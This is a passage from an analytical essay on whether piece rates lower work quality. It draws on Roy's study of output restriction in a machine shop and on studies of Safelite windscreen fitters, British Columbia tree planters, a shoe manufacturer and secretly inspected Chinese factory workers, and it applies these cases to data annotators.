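Even if every figure is right, the case is a weak test of whether piece rates lower quality that nobody measures, because missed defects already affected the inspectors' pay and could get them fired before the piece rate began. Taylor was testing a remedy. His results suggest that frequent blind checks can keep accuracy from falling while people work much faster, if substantial pay depends on those checks. The results also fit the multitask model's prediction for an employer who pays for both speed and accuracy.

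Comparing June with July would have been a better test of the danger. In both months the over-inspectors were at work and the day was ten and a half hours long, but the inspectors earned a day wage in June and a piece rate in July. Taylor gives the output for both months but not the accuracy. Missed defects might have fallen sharply when the checks began in the spring and then risen gradually under the piece rate, and his before-and-after figure would not show the rise.

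The inspectors could also make the opposite mistake and reject good balls. A woman whose pay depended on missing few defects could protect herself by rejecting every ball she doubted, which is quicker than looking again. The foreman counted the perfect balls in his special lots, so he could have worked out how many were rejected, but Taylor reports only the bad balls that got through. If the inspectors did sacrifice some accuracy for speed, they most likely did so by rejecting more good balls.

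## Machine-shop workers who held back output

Hart's argument and the multitask model both assume that pieceworkers speed up when each extra piece earns them more. The sociologist Donald Roy worked among pieceworkers who often did the opposite. In 1944 he took a job as a drill operator near Chicago to support himself while studying for a doctorate. For ten months he wrote up each day's events afterwards, without telling the managers or the other men. His 1952 article *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop*, published in French as *Deux formes de freinage dans un atelier de mécanique*, describes output restriction, in which workers deliberately produce less than they could (Roy, 2000).

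### Two clusters of earnings

Each job in the shop had its own price per piece, and the firm credited operators only for pieces that inspectors accepted. Roy's group also had a guaranteed base rate of 85 cents an hour, which operators received even if their pieces came to less. Operators who earned at least that much from their pieces were "making out".

Roy spent 1,350.9 hours on piecework between November 1944 and August 1945. The table groups those hours by the hourly value of the pieces he turned in.

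| Value of pieces per hour | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not recorded, but under 85 cents | 103.9 | 7.7% |
| 5–34 cents | 103.8 | 7.7% |
| 35–54 cents | 294.6 | 21.8% |
| 55–84 cents | 179.2 | 13.3% |
| 85 cents–$1.14 | 88.6 | 6.6% |
| $1.15–$1.24 | 83.0 | 6.1% |
| $1.25–$1.34 | 496.3 | 36.7% |
| $1.65–$1.74 | 1.5 | 0.1% |

Roy's piecework hours form two clusters by earnings, one around 45 cents and a much tighter one just above $1.25. If the jobs had simply varied in difficulty, most of the hours should have fallen between them. Inexperience doesn't explain the pattern either. Roy made out in 28% of his piecework hours up to the end of February and 66% after that, but both periods have two clusters.

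Roy's explanation is that the operators sorted jobs into two kinds, with the dividing line at about $1.00 an hour. On a "gravy" job, which could pay well above the base rate, they worked up to an agreed ceiling and stopped. On a "stinker", which could not, they eased off and took the guaranteed 85 cents an hour. A man who found that a job would pay only 95 cents might let his output fall to 50 cents' worth, because the extra 10 cents an hour wasn't worth a day of hard work.

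Operators lost little pay by holding back output because they were guaranteed 85 cents an hour. When their piecework earnings were below that, an extra piece added nothing to their pay, so Roy was in effect on a time rate for about half of his piecework hours.

### Why the men kept to a ceiling

The personnel office had told Roy that drill operators averaged $1.25 an hour. Jack Starkey, the experienced operator he watched in his first days, was furious at the word "average" and said $1.25 was the most anyone could safely turn in. Starkey said that if he turned in $1.50 an hour, the Methods Department would retime the job the next day and halve the price. He told Roy about two men on the same machine who had competed until they reached $1.65. The firm halved the price, and they were stuck with the job because nobody else wanted it. After Roy turned in $10.50 for an eight-hour day, Starkey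 explained that he could turn in as much as $1.29 an hour, but not $1.30.

Holding back can earn a worker more in the long run. Suppose a piece pays 25 cents and an operator can make eight an hour. Turning in five an hour earns $50 for a 40-hour week. Turning in eight earns $80 the first week, but the firm notices and halves the price, so the same work earns $40 a week after that.

| Weeks on the job | Earnings at five an hour | Earnings at eight an hour |
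|---|---|---|
| 2 | $100 | $120 |
| 4 | $200 | $200 |
| 10 | $500 | $440 |

Over ten weeks, the fast worker makes 3,200 pieces instead of 2,000 but earns $60 less if the piece rate is cut. An operator who cares only about money should therefore hold back for the ten weeks only if the chance of a cut is above about 83%. One who also likes an easier day would hold back at a lower chance.

A worker who expects to leave within a month earns more by working fast, but the next person on the machine gets the lower piece rate. The other workers so have a reason to enforce the ceiling. The day after Roy first reached $1.25, Joe Mucha, who ran the same drill on the day shift, warned him not to go any higher. Joiner and Kennedy report that workers elsewhere refused to work with "pace-setters". Taylor overheard a twelve-year-old golf caddy, paid by the hour, tell an eager newcomer that the other boys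 would beat him if he walked too fast.

Workers may still fear rate cuts even when management promises not to make them. Roy's workmates believed that the Methods Department could always alter the tooling slightly and set a new price. Roy quotes John Mills, a former telephone engineer, who said that Western Electric was known for never cutting a piece price, but that when a job paid too well, its engineers redesigned the job and set new terms.

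Economists call this kind of restriction the ratchet effect, because high output today leads the employer to expect more tomorrow. *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016) notes that anecdotes about it are plentiful but that it is hard to identify in real workplaces. Roy also cautioned that the men's talk of rate cuts did not prove that fear of cuts caused the ceiling, and that a proper test would have to remove the fear and see whether output rose.

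### How much output the shop lost

Roy made several estimates of the lost time.

| Type of restriction | Hours lost in an eight-hour day | Possible rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, Roy's recorded idle time, March–August | 1.39 | 21% |
| Ceiling, the same for July and August only | about 2 | 33% |
| Ceiling, judged by Roy's best trial speeds on 20 jobs | 2.9 | 57% |
| Slowdown on one badly paid job | 3.5 | 78% |
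| Slowdown before a job had a price | 4.8 | 150% |

The figures for idle time are the most solid. The 2.9 hours is probably too high as a measure of the time lost because of the ceiling. Roy applied his best speeds to all 786.5 hours he had spent on the 20 jobs, but he turned in $1.25 an hour or more for only 497.8 hours in the whole ten months. He was therefore below the ceiling for at least 289 of the 786.5 hours, presumably in many cases because he was still learning the job. Roy thought the 2.9 hours was too low, because the best operators would have beaten his speeds if they had had a reason to try.

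The last row comes from a single job. Operators worked slowly on new jobs so the time-study men would set a generous price. Two workmates told Roy to take it easy on a batch of gears, and he made 64 in a day. The next day the job had a price of $7.95 per hundred, and he made 150 in seven and a half hours.

The badly paid job in the table was a hinge base for a jack, and the men on Starkey's machine disputed its price for at least nine months. It paid 23 cents, and they wanted 38. They said they could make three an hour but would make two until they got a decent price. The firm eventually raised the price to 28 cents and then to 31. Al McCann, one of the operators, insisted that each hinge base took 16 minutes, a rate of just under four an hour. A few weeks later he gave up hope of another price increase, turned up the speed of his machine, and was soon finishing a day's quota in six hours,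 at more than five an hour.

McCann said he had been sick of hanging around all evening. Roy also found it exhausting to stand waiting for a slow drill. This fits the assumption in Hong and colleagues' model that doing very little is unpleasant in itself, and suggests that workers hold back for the money rather than because they enjoy idling.

Roy considered himself about average for his shift, with four men clearly better than him and seven worse. But his evidence comes from one shop in wartime. Jean-Michel Chapoulie's introduction to Roy's *Un sociologue à l'usine* explains that in 1944 a worker who left one firm might have to wait sixty days for permission to join another, and that labour was so scarce that Roy's employer rarely dismissed anyone. The unions had also promised not to strike, so slowdowns were one of the few ways left to put pressure on an employer. A firm that could easily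 replace McCann would not have tolerated nine months of restricted output.

### What happened to quality

Roy measured time and earnings in detail, but his 1952 article gives no scrap or defect rates. It therefore can't show whether men who held back made better pieces than men who raced.

The ceiling limited how much the men turned in, not how fast they worked. Ed Sokolsky, on the night shift, said he once did ten hours' work in four and idled for the rest of the night. His partner on the day shift, with senior managers about, had to spread the same work over eight hours. Roy sometimes kept finished pieces in a "kitty" to turn in another day. A man with two spare hours a day has time to be careful, but he can still rush every piece and spend those hours resting.

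In the hinge-base dispute, McCann reported that Starkey had threatened to make the quota but turn every piece into scrap if the firm did not raise the price. Roy does not report that Starkey ever did so, but the threat suggests another danger. Workers may use poor quality to bargain, whereas in the multitask model it is a side effect of haste. When McCann finally sped up, he was prepared to burn out his tools, the kind of damage to shared equipment that Holmstrom and Milgrom warned about, though the tools lasted the shift.

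The inspectors may not have been a reliable safeguard either. *Efficiency and the Fix* (Roy, 1954) reported that five service groups secretly helped the operators get round the rules, and that this alliance defeated a series of management attempts to change how the firm controlled production. *The Tool Crib* (Karlsson, 2012) describes such an arrangement at an American machine shop, where the operators were convinced that nobody could "make out" by following instructions. Their main helpers were inspectors, tool-crib attendants, stockmen, time-checkers and the men who set up the machines.

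An inspector who approves a good piece quickly saves an operator from standing idle and does no harm, but one who passes a bad piece as a favour removes the only link between the operator's pay and the quality of the work. Roy's account of the alliance is mainly about control and efficiency and does not establish that more bad pieces got through. In the 1952 article he argued that many of management's rules, though meant to speed up production, slowed it down, so breaking them may often have helped the firm. Still, Taylor's blind re-inspections guarded against this kind of favour between inspectors and operators.

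### Disagreements about motive

Output restriction was well known before Roy. Stanley Mathewson's 1931 book, *Restriction of Output Among Unorganized Workers*, described it among workers who had no union, so the practice does not depend on one. The most famous case was the bank wiring room at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant, which Fritz Roethlisberger and William Dickson described in *Management and the Worker* (1939). The men there kept output to a group norm, or "bogey", and used sarcasm, ridicule and "binging" (a punch on the arm) to discipline anyone who departed from it.

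Elton Mayo, the best-known interpreter of the Hawthorne research, thought the men were confused. He argued that managers followed a purely economic logic and kept changing the work as technology changed. The workers could not follow this logic or build stable customs of their own, so they resisted out of frustration. Roy disagreed, because his workmates talked about money constantly and could explain exactly how a rate cut would hurt them. He conceded that he could not rule out Mayo's explanation for his own shop. But Mills's account of redesigned jobs suggests that the men at Western Electric may have understood their employer quite well.

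In 1974 another Chicago doctoral student, Michael Burawoy, took a machine-shop job at an engine plant. While reading Roy's thesis, he recognized one detail after another, and finally the number of his own union local. He was working for Roy's old company, now under new owners. Burawoy saw much the same restriction of output and the same alliances with other departments. But as Fournier (1996) describes in *Deux regards sur le travail ouvrier*, he reversed Roy's question, asking why workers agreed to produce as much as they did rather than why they refused to produce more.

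Burawoy noticed that Roy had carefully added up the time the men wasted but had not asked why they did not waste more. He also caught himself taking physical risks to make one more piece for a company he had no wish to enrich. In the Social Science Space interview *Michael Burawoy on Sociology and the Workplace*, he said the plant had organized workers' consent to work hard, so it did not need to force them.

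The two accounts are compatible, since men can race to reach a target and then stop. But they imply different risks for quality. If Burawoy is right about how hard men worked to reach the ceiling, haste could lower quality even though total output stays flat.

### Could annotators do the same?

The ceiling on output in Roy's shop depended on three conditions: the men expected to be given the same job again, they knew what everyone else was turning in, and they could make life unpleasant for anyone who exceeded the ceiling.

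An annotator on Mechanical Turk usually has none of these. If workers finish a batch quickly, the client may well offer less for the next one, but someone else may do that batch. One worker slowing down would not protect the price, because thousands of strangers can keep working at full speed. Without a guaranteed wage, idling on a badly paid task earns nothing, so it makes more sense to leave it. In the worked example, going fast is then the better choice, as it was for the operator who would be gone within a month.

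Alkhatib and colleagues expect the dispersal of online workers to limit collective action until the workers have platforms for coordinating. George Airy's human computers also had little chance to compare their circumstances or organize, because he dismissed them at 23 and they had little contact with one another. Today's crowd workers have forums where they could in principle agree on a pace. But a forum wouldn't show them who broke the agreement, whereas Joe Mucha could count Roy's pieces every morning.

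Annotators who work for one company for months are closer to Roy's position. They may share an office or a group chat, and they can expect their employer to raise the quota if they beat it easily. They would gain most by working slowly in the first days of a project, while managers work out how long an item should take. If they slowed down as much as Roy did on his gears, managers would conclude that each item takes two and a half times as long as it does.

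There seems to be no study of annotators comparable to Roy's, and no direct evidence that they hide their speed or use forums to set limits on output. They may rarely do either, but both would be hard to detect. Roy's workmates hid their restriction of output from management, and he could not always tell why a man next to him was idle. An annotator can finish an item in twenty seconds and wait another forty before submitting it. The recorded time would be a minute, which a manager might take as a sign of care.

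## Windscreen fitters, tree planters and shoemakers

Roy studied one shop under one pay scheme, so he could not tell how his workmates would have behaved on an hourly wage. Economists have since found employers that used both schemes for the same job, including an American windscreen company, tree-planting firms in Canada and an American shoe manufacturer. In all three industries, workers seem to have produced more on piece rates. There is less evidence on quality, and much of it concerns who had to pay for mistakes.

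### Safelite's windscreen fitters

Safelite Glass Corporation of Columbus, Ohio, was the largest installer of car windscreens in the United States. In the early 1990s it set up a computer system that recorded how much glass each fitter installed. According to *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)* (Hall, Lazear and Madigan, 2000), managers were astonished that fitters averaged only 2.5 pieces of glass a day, when fitting a windscreen generally took less than an hour. One manager complained that some fitters spent too much time playing cards. Other fitters drove to customers who weren't there, and the warehouse supplied the wrong part for 10 to 20 percent of jobs.

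During 1994 and 1995 Safelite moved its fitters from hourly wages to a piece rate that averaged about $20, starting in areas where wages were low. Fitters whose piece earnings came to less than about $11 an hour still got that amount, which was close to the old wage. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, found that output per worker rose by 44%.

An earlier version of the paper, Lazear (1996), sets out the calculation. Lazear had monthly records for 3,707 fitters over 19 months, and because the change was gradual, most of them had worked under both schemes. The simple average rose 20%, from 2.69 pieces of glass a day to 3.23. But demand for windscreens varies with the weather, and adjusting for the month and year raised the estimate to 0.36 on a logarithmic scale. Lazear reads this as 36% there, but the exact conversion is e^0.36 − 1, or 43%, which probably explains most of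 the gap between the two versions' estimates.

When Lazear compared each fitter only with himself, the estimate fell to 0.20, or about 22%. Roughly half the gain therefore came from the same people fitting more glass. Most of the rest came from changes in who worked there, since piece rates appeal most to fast workers. More fitters left after the change, but the most productive did not. The order in which Safelite switched its fitters may also account for some of the gain.

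Safelite protected quality by making fitters pay for their mistakes. A fitter whose windscreen broke had to buy the new glass and install it in his own time, and he got no paid jobs until he had done so. Suppose the glass costs $100 and rushing a job saves 15 minutes, in which the fitter can earn another $5. A breakage costs him $120, including $20 for an hour of unpaid work. He then gains from rushing only if it raises the chance of a breakage by less than about four percentage points.

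Safelite also used a system that assigned the unpaid repair to a randomly chosen fitter in the same shop. In a shop of four, the fitter at fault would do his own repair one time in four and lose an average of $5 in working time. If the firm paid for the glass, he would lose nothing on average by rushing, even if every windscreen he rushed broke. His colleagues restrained him, since they knew whose work they were redoing and pressed him to improve or resign.

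Lazear argues that charging the fitter leads him to take the right amount of care, but the 1996 version doesn't count breakages under either pay scheme. Other economists cite the published study as a case in which quality held up. If it did, the charge may not be the only reason. At 2.69 pieces of glass a day, fitters spent less than three hours out of eight on fitting. They could do another job without hurrying any installation, by spending less time playing cards or by checking the part before they left the warehouse. The charge also worked only for faults that someone noticed. Lazear says most problems showed up quickly as broken glass, but a badly glued windscreen might look fine until the car crashed.

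### Tree planters in British Columbia

Tree-planting firms in British Columbia bid for contracts to replant logged land at a fixed price per tree. A planter digs a hole, puts in a seedling and fills the hole, about 900 times a day. The firm can count a day's work by subtracting the seedlings a planter brings back from the number it handed out, but this count also includes any seedlings the planter threw away.

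A properly planted seedling stands upright, at the right distance from its neighbours, in a spot that won't flood. Its roots are straight and the soil around them is firm. The government or the logging company inspects the planting, and a firm that does bad work can be fined and lose its chances of future contracts. Most firms employ one supervisor for about every ten planters and can fine planters for badly planted trees.

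Paarsch and Shearer (2000), in *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages, and Incentive Effects*, studied the payroll of a tree-planting firm. They estimated that piece rates raised the number of trees planted by 22.6%, but that only part of the increase was valuable, because planters responded partly by lowering quality.

They inferred this loss of quality from a model because they had no data on how well anyone had planted, as they explain in an earlier version of the paper (Paarsch and Shearer, 1996). The records covered 17 planters in 1991, who averaged 977 trees a day on piece rates and 614 on fixed wages. But the firm tended to pay fixed wages on difficult ground, where anyone would plant fewer trees. To separate the effect of the pay from the effect of the ground, Paarsch and Shearer modelled both the firm's choice of pay scheme and the planters' response to it.

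In the model, supervision ensures a minimum number of well-planted trees, and a planter on piece rates decides how many more to plant and whether to plant them properly. Planting *n* extra trees properly takes effort equivalent to losing *an*² in pay, where *a* is larger on harder ground. Planting them badly takes no effort but brings an expected fine of *bn*². At a piece rate of *r*, a planter who works properly gains most by planting *r*/2*a* extra trees, for a net gain of *r*²/4*a*. The same formulas apply to bad planting, with *b* in place of *a*. The table uses invented values of 0.0002 for *a* on soft ground, 0.0005 for *a* on rocky ground, and 0.0004 for *b*.

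| Ground and terms | Extra trees and gain, planted properly | Extra trees and gain, planted badly |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, 20 cents a tree | 500 trees, $50 | 250 trees, $25 |
| Rocky, 20 cents | 200 trees, $20 | 250 trees, $25 |
| Rocky, 30 cents | 300 trees, $45 | 375 trees, $56 |
| Rocky, 20 cents, expected fine doubled | 200 trees, $20 | 125 trees, $12.50 |

The planter works properly on soft ground and cheats on rocky ground. Raising the piece rate doesn't change that choice, because it increases the rewards of good and bad planting in the same proportion. The higher rate only leads to more badly planted trees on the rocky ground. Doubling the expected fine makes the planter work properly there too. The firm's other remedy is to pay a fixed wage on rocky ground, which removes any reason to plant extra trees badly.

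The model fits what managers told Paarsch and Shearer about their choice of pay, but it doesn't measure how many seedlings died. The estimates also vary with the method. In the 1996 version, incentives accounted for 9.1% of output on piece rates, a gain of about 10%, which is less than half the later figure.

In *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, Shearer (2004) controlled for differences in the ground by running an experiment. He took three blocks of land, each with similar ground throughout, and split each into a piece-rate part and a fixed-wage part. Nine men, picked at random from a firm's planters, worked equal numbers of days under each scheme. They didn't know about the experiment. Managers told them the firm had not yet agreed a price per tree for some of the land.

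| Piece rate on the block | Trees a day, piece rate | Trees a day, fixed wage | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 cents | 1,390 | 1,157 | 20% |
| 18 cents | 1,501 | 1,142 | 31% |
| 20 cents | 944 | 873 | 8% |

Over 120 planter-days, the gain averaged about 20%, and labour cost per tree was 13% lower on piece rates. This is good evidence about quantity. On quality, Shearer writes only that the firm controlled it and that there were no differences between the two schemes. That could mean the trees were equally good, as Hong and colleagues interpret it, or that the checks were equally strict.

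Paarsch and Shearer's model implies that planters are most tempted to cheat on the block with the hardest ground, and dumping seedlings is an easy way to raise the count. Yet the men there planted only 71 more trees a day on piece rates, so they probably weren't dumping many, though this is weak evidence. The same person supervised both schemes, so the men may have thought they would be caught.

### A shoe manufacturer that gave up piece rates

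Freeman and Kleiner (2005), in *The Last American Shoe Manufacturers*, studied a firm they call Big Foot, which moved in the opposite direction. It made work shoes and sports boots in two unionized plants. By 1991 its pieceworkers were earning about $20 an hour, roughly twice their base rate, because piece rates had not kept pace with better methods. In the early 1990s the firm switched to hourly wages and to continuous flow production, which aims to keep shoes moving from one worker to the next instead of leaving them in racks.

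The loss of productivity from the change was modest at most. Freeman and Kleiner estimate that productivity was about 6% higher under piece rates, or 3% in another version of their calculation. One manager's figures suggest that it rose after the change, once all production workers are counted. Output at that plant fell from 1.51 pairs per worker-hour to 0.81 during the change and then recovered to 1.3, but the 1.51 leaves out the quarter of production workers who only moved materials around. Including them lowers the old figure to about 1.13.

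Output was highest just before the switch to hourly pay. Big Foot had announced that each worker's hourly wage would depend on recent piece earnings, and production rose 11 to 13 percent above its usual level (on the logarithmic scale). The workers had evidently been holding back, like Roy's workmates, though they may also have been working at a pace they could not have kept up.

Freeman and Kleiner estimated how the change affected profit by working out what the firm's 1996 accounts would have looked like if it had kept piece rates.

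| 1996, $ million | Hourly wages (actual) | Piece rates (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 135.1 | 137.6 |
| Labour | 19.6 | 23.4 |
| Materials | 50.5 | 56.4 |
| Compensation for injured workers | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Left over | 64.7 | 56.2 |

The firm gained about $8.5 million, and the largest saving was on materials. Pieceworkers lose money whenever they run out of work, so Big Foot had kept piles of leather on the factory floor and racks of half-finished shoes between jobs, and had bought extra warehouse space. Pieceworkers in a hurry also spoiled more leather, even though the firm docked their pay for waste. The saving on materials is an estimate that assumes they would otherwise have stayed at their 1989 share of revenue.

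Piece rates were also bad for the machines, as Holmstrom and Milgrom had warned they might be. A manager told Freeman and Kleiner that it was not unusual for workers to disable their machines so that nobody else could use them.

Product variety was another reason to give up piece rates, because each new style needed a new set of rates. Big Foot sold 106 styles in 1985 and 187 in 1996, and went from introducing six new styles a year to 13. Freeman and Kleiner estimate that piece rates would have added $8.1 million of output in 1996 but lost the firm $5.6 million in sales because it would have introduced fewer styles.

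Defects rose after Big Foot dropped piece rates, and more of its shoes went to wholesalers as factory seconds, at half the normal price. Freeman and Kleiner attribute the rise to the time workers needed to learn the new production lines. The firm had also cut six inspectors' jobs at each plant, so the rise can't be attributed to hourly pay. Still, critics of piecework would have expected defects to fall. Cutting the inspectors saved about $0.5 million, a small part of the $8.5 million. Big Foot could therefore afford to inspect pieceworkers' shoes, and it gave up piece rates mainly for other reasons.

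Nor did piece rates guarantee success elsewhere. Freeman and Kleiner note that Safelite filed for bankruptcy protection in 2000.

### Charging for a bad label

Safelite's fitters bore nearly the whole cost of a breakage, and usually bore it soon, because the customer complained and the firm knew who had done the job. In tree planting, the firm paid the fine and could recover some of it from the planter. A supervisor could catch a crooked seedling the same day, but folded roots are hidden and the tree may take months to die. Big Foot itself bore the loss when it sold a bad pair of shoes at half price. Several people had worked on each pair, and a badly cut piece could sit in a rack for days before the next worker found the mistake. The Chinese factories that Hong and colleagues studied were even less able to hold workers responsible for defects, because inspectors there did not identify who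 had made a faulty unit.

A client can trace a label to its maker at least as easily as Safelite could trace a windscreen to its fitter, since annotation software can store the worker's account number with every item. Discovering that the label is bad is much harder, because no customer will report a cyclist that an annotator failed to mark. A dead seedling stays where the planter put it, but the developer mixes the mislabelled photograph with a great many others to train a model. If the finished car is poor at spotting cyclists, it may be very hard to tell which labels were responsible.

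The client therefore has to look for mistakes, and the usual penalty of refusing to pay for a bad label is too small to matter much. Suppose a label pays 5 cents. A careful annotator does one a minute without mistakes and earns $3 an hour. A careless one does three a minute, gets a fifth of them wrong, and earns $9. Even if the client found all 36 bad labels and refused to pay for them, the careless annotator would lose only $1.80 and still earn more than twice as much as the careful one. To make carelessness unprofitable, the client would have to take back about 17 cents for each bad label. If it rechecked only one label in 20, it would have to take back $3.33 for each bad label it found, or 67 times the pay for the label.

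Few people would accept fines like that, and an online worker who owed a lot could abandon the account. The risk of losing a steady, well-paid job could serve the same purpose, as it did for Taylor's inspectors, but many annotators have no such job.

To charge workers for mistakes, the client must also know who is at fault. A fitter can hardly dispute a broken windscreen. But an annotator who spent ten minutes checking whether two medicines are safe together may disagree with a reviewer who spent thirty seconds on the same pair of answers. A client who trusts the reviewer would then fine the annotator, who did the better work.

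## Chinese factories where quality was secretly inspected

Safelite's fitters paid for their own breakages, and the tree planters in British Columbia risked fines. To study how workers behave when they don't expect mistakes to be traced to them, researchers have to trace the mistakes secretly. Hong and colleagues did this at five firms in southern Fujian, on China's south-eastern coast, in nine sessions between April 2009 and July 2012. Their study is the closest industrial test of the prediction about annotators.

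### The bonus and the hidden inspectors

The 126 workers packed attachments for GPS devices, assembled alarms, packed wall clocks or made parts for clocks. Three of the five firms paid 64 of the workers a fixed hourly wage. The other two paid the remaining 62 by the piece, possibly with a small fixed sum on top. Managers at all five firms counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5% of it. They did not record who had made the inspected units, so a careless worker ran almost no risk of being caught.

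The researchers hired inspectors to check every unit and record who made it. The inspectors worked in a separate room or when the workers were off duty. Because a unit could have several mistakes, the researchers calculated the defect rate by dividing the number of mistakes by the number of possible mistakes. At the alarm factory, a worker plugged a circuit into a shell, stuck on a label, brushed some of the items, folded the instructions and boxed everything. If each step allows one mistake, a worker who boxes 24 alarms an hour could make 120 mistakes in that hour, and making three would give a defect rate of 2.5%.

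A session usually lasted three days. On the first day everyone worked for their usual pay. On the second, a random half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for that day, while the others received a letter that only thanked them for their hard work. On the third day the two groups swapped. The workers did not know about the experiment, and the bonus did not look odd, because the factories sometimes offered similar ones in busy seasons.

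Workers earned a piece-rate bonus for output above an hourly target. In one session, they wedged components into clock modules at an average of about 600 an hour. The target was 700, with a bonus of 0.2 yuan for each unit above it. A worker who made 720 units in 57 working minutes worked at a rate of 758 an hour and earned a bonus of 11.6 yuan. In a later session at the same factory, the average bonus for the day was 25 yuan, about 40% of the usual daily pay of 60 to 65 yuan (around $10), and the highest was 111 yuan.

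Roy's workmates worked more slowly than they could because they expected fast work to lower the price of a job permanently. The Fujian workers had less to fear, since they were told in the letter that the scheme would last only for the day.

### More output and more mistakes

The researchers collected 2,272 hourly records of output and defects. They estimate that the bonus raised output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%, compared with the thank-you letter alone. When a worker's hourly output was 1% higher, their defect rate was about 1.87% higher. The results differed greatly between workers on the two kinds of usual pay.

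| | Usual pay by the hour | Usual pay by the piece |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect of the bonus on output | +29.0% | +3.7% |
| Estimated effect of the bonus on the defect rate | +97.0% | Not significant |
| Average defect rate, first day | 1.904% | 0.132% |
| Average defect rate, letter only | 2.367% | 0.123% |
| Average defect rate, bonus | 3.161% | 0.125% |

These figures come from the 2015 version of the study. The 2018 article by Hong and colleagues has the same central finding, that workers traded quality for quantity but the effect was statistically significant only for those on a flat wage. The 2013 version gives bigger gains in output, such as 50.1% for hourly workers, because it compares the bonus with the first day instead of the letter.

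The size of the effect on quality is less certain than its direction. On a simple average, the hourly workers' defect rate rose by a third, from 2.367% to 3.161%, far less than 97%. The 97% is an estimate on a logarithmic scale, and an exact conversion would make it 164%. Zero has no logarithm, and about a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, so Hong and colleagues added 0.0000001 to every defect rate. On the resulting scale, doubling a defect rate of 1% adds about 0.7, while going from zero to 1% adds about 11.5, so the estimate depends heavily on how many hours were free of defects.

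A worker who makes more units in an hour is more likely to make at least one mistake, even with the same care over each unit, so some of the estimated rise may come from higher output. The researchers got the same pattern when they added other small numbers and when they used the defect rate itself, so the bonus probably did lower quality. A rise of about a third is the safer estimate. Even so, the difference in average defect rates between the bonus and the letter, across all workers, is not quite significant at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.060).

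The factories still got more good units. The hourly workers averaged 89 units an hour with the letter and 117 with the bonus. Assuming at most one defect per unit, that would be about 87 good units and two bad ones with the letter, and 113 good and four bad with the bonus. A factory might welcome the change if it can mend or discard a bad clock, but a developer might not if they train a model on all 117 labels without knowing which four are wrong.

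### What the thank-you letter changed

The letter offered no money, yet output was about 9% higher on the day of the letter than on the first day. Nearly all of the rise came from the hourly workers, whose output rose 21.1%. The pieceworkers' rise of 1.2% was not significant. Perhaps the hourly workers took the letter as a sign that managers were watching, and had more room to speed up.

Output rose by 25.6% with the bonus, but more than a third of that gain also appeared in the letter-only group, so the full increase cannot be attributed to the bonus. On the letter day, the hourly workers worked about a fifth faster, yet the estimated defect rate did not rise. The researchers conclude that the work can be done faster without more mistakes, which suggests that workers on the bonus chose to take less care.

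The plain averages fit this less well, since the hourly workers' defect rate rose from 1.904% on the first day to 2.367% with the letter. The first day was shorter in some sessions than in others, so its average mixes the jobs in different proportions, which may explain the rise. But the letter may also have lowered quality slightly.

The effect of the bonus on output varied widely between days. Among the hourly workers, relative to each group's first day, those with the bonus outproduced those with the letter by about 14% on the second day and 58% on the third. The workers who got the bonus on the third day had already had a day to hear what the others were earning, which may have made them more motivated. The 29.0% figure is an average of these two very different days, so it is not a reliable guide to the effect of a permanent bonus.

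### When managers could see the quality

Two of the researchers, Tanjim Hossain and John List, had already tested output bonuses in one of the same factories, in *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory* (2012). Hong and colleagues report that the earlier experiment found no sign of workers giving up quality for quantity. The bonus depended only on quantity in both experiments, but in the earlier one managers could see the quality of the work, so workers could expect them to notice carelessness, which could hurt a worker's standing.

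This comparison is suggestive, but the two experiments used different tasks, and a job that is easy to inspect may also be easy to do well at speed. Experiments that vary the amount of checking within one job are more convincing, and Heywood and colleagues describe two besides their own. At a call centre that raised donations, employees cheated less when the firm monitored them more closely. In Malawi, monitoring led workers to improve quality but produce somewhat less.

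In an experiment at the *Journal of Public Economics*, the same people did some of their work under their own names and some anonymously. The journal paid academic referees for sending in their reports on time. The referees became much faster, and the quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew who they were, did not fall. Their reports to the authors, who did not know who they were, became slightly shorter. Shorter reports are not necessarily worse, but the only sign of reduced effort was in this anonymous part of the work.

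Quality can rise along with output. In *Framing manipulations in contests*, Hong, Hossain and List (2015) had pairs of teams at a Chinese high-tech factory compete for a week for a bonus, which went to the team with the higher average hourly output. Output rose and defect rates fell. The charity's envelope packers also made fewer mistakes under a piece rate, perhaps because these temporary workers took it as a sign that their work would be closely checked. The 126 workers in the secret inspections were regular employees who knew how lightly managers inspected their jobs, so a one-day bonus gave them little reason to expect more checks.

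### Adding a piece rate and already having one

For the pieceworkers, the experiment measured the effect of adding a further piece rate for a day to the one they already earned, so their results don't show that piece rates leave quality intact. According to the multitask model, these workers may have lowered their quality long before the researchers arrived. If a worker's quality would be 10 on an hourly wage, 7 under the usual piece rate and 6.8 with the further one, the experiment would measure only the final drop of 0.2.

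The simplest form of the model does not predict such a small second step. In the worked example, with *k* at 0.5, doubling the piece rate from 3 to 6 would also double the loss of quality. To explain why pieceworkers react less, Hong and colleagues add the assumption that each further increase in speed is harder than the last, and that this difficulty rises sharply enough compared with the difficulty of taking care. Someone already working close to full speed would then have little speed to gain by giving up more quality. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers themselves call it speculative.

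The bonus may also have been a weaker incentive for the pieceworkers. In each session the target was roughly one standard deviation above average output on the first day. The hourly workers reached it in 87.1% of their hours with the bonus, and the pieceworkers in 30.5%. A clock worker who normally makes 600 units an hour and cannot get past 700 earns no bonus by making 650. The pieceworkers barely sped up, so the experiment hardly tested whether working faster would make them careless.

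The change in the pieceworkers' defect rate from the first day was not statistically significant, but the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 40% to more than a tripling. The plain averages are more reassuring, since they stayed at roughly one mistake in every 800 chances. But when the researchers related defects to output, the estimated rise in defects for each extra 1% of output was larger for pieceworkers (3.84%) than for hourly workers (1.70%). The pieceworkers' figure is too imprecise to show whether they were more prone to mistakes at higher speed.

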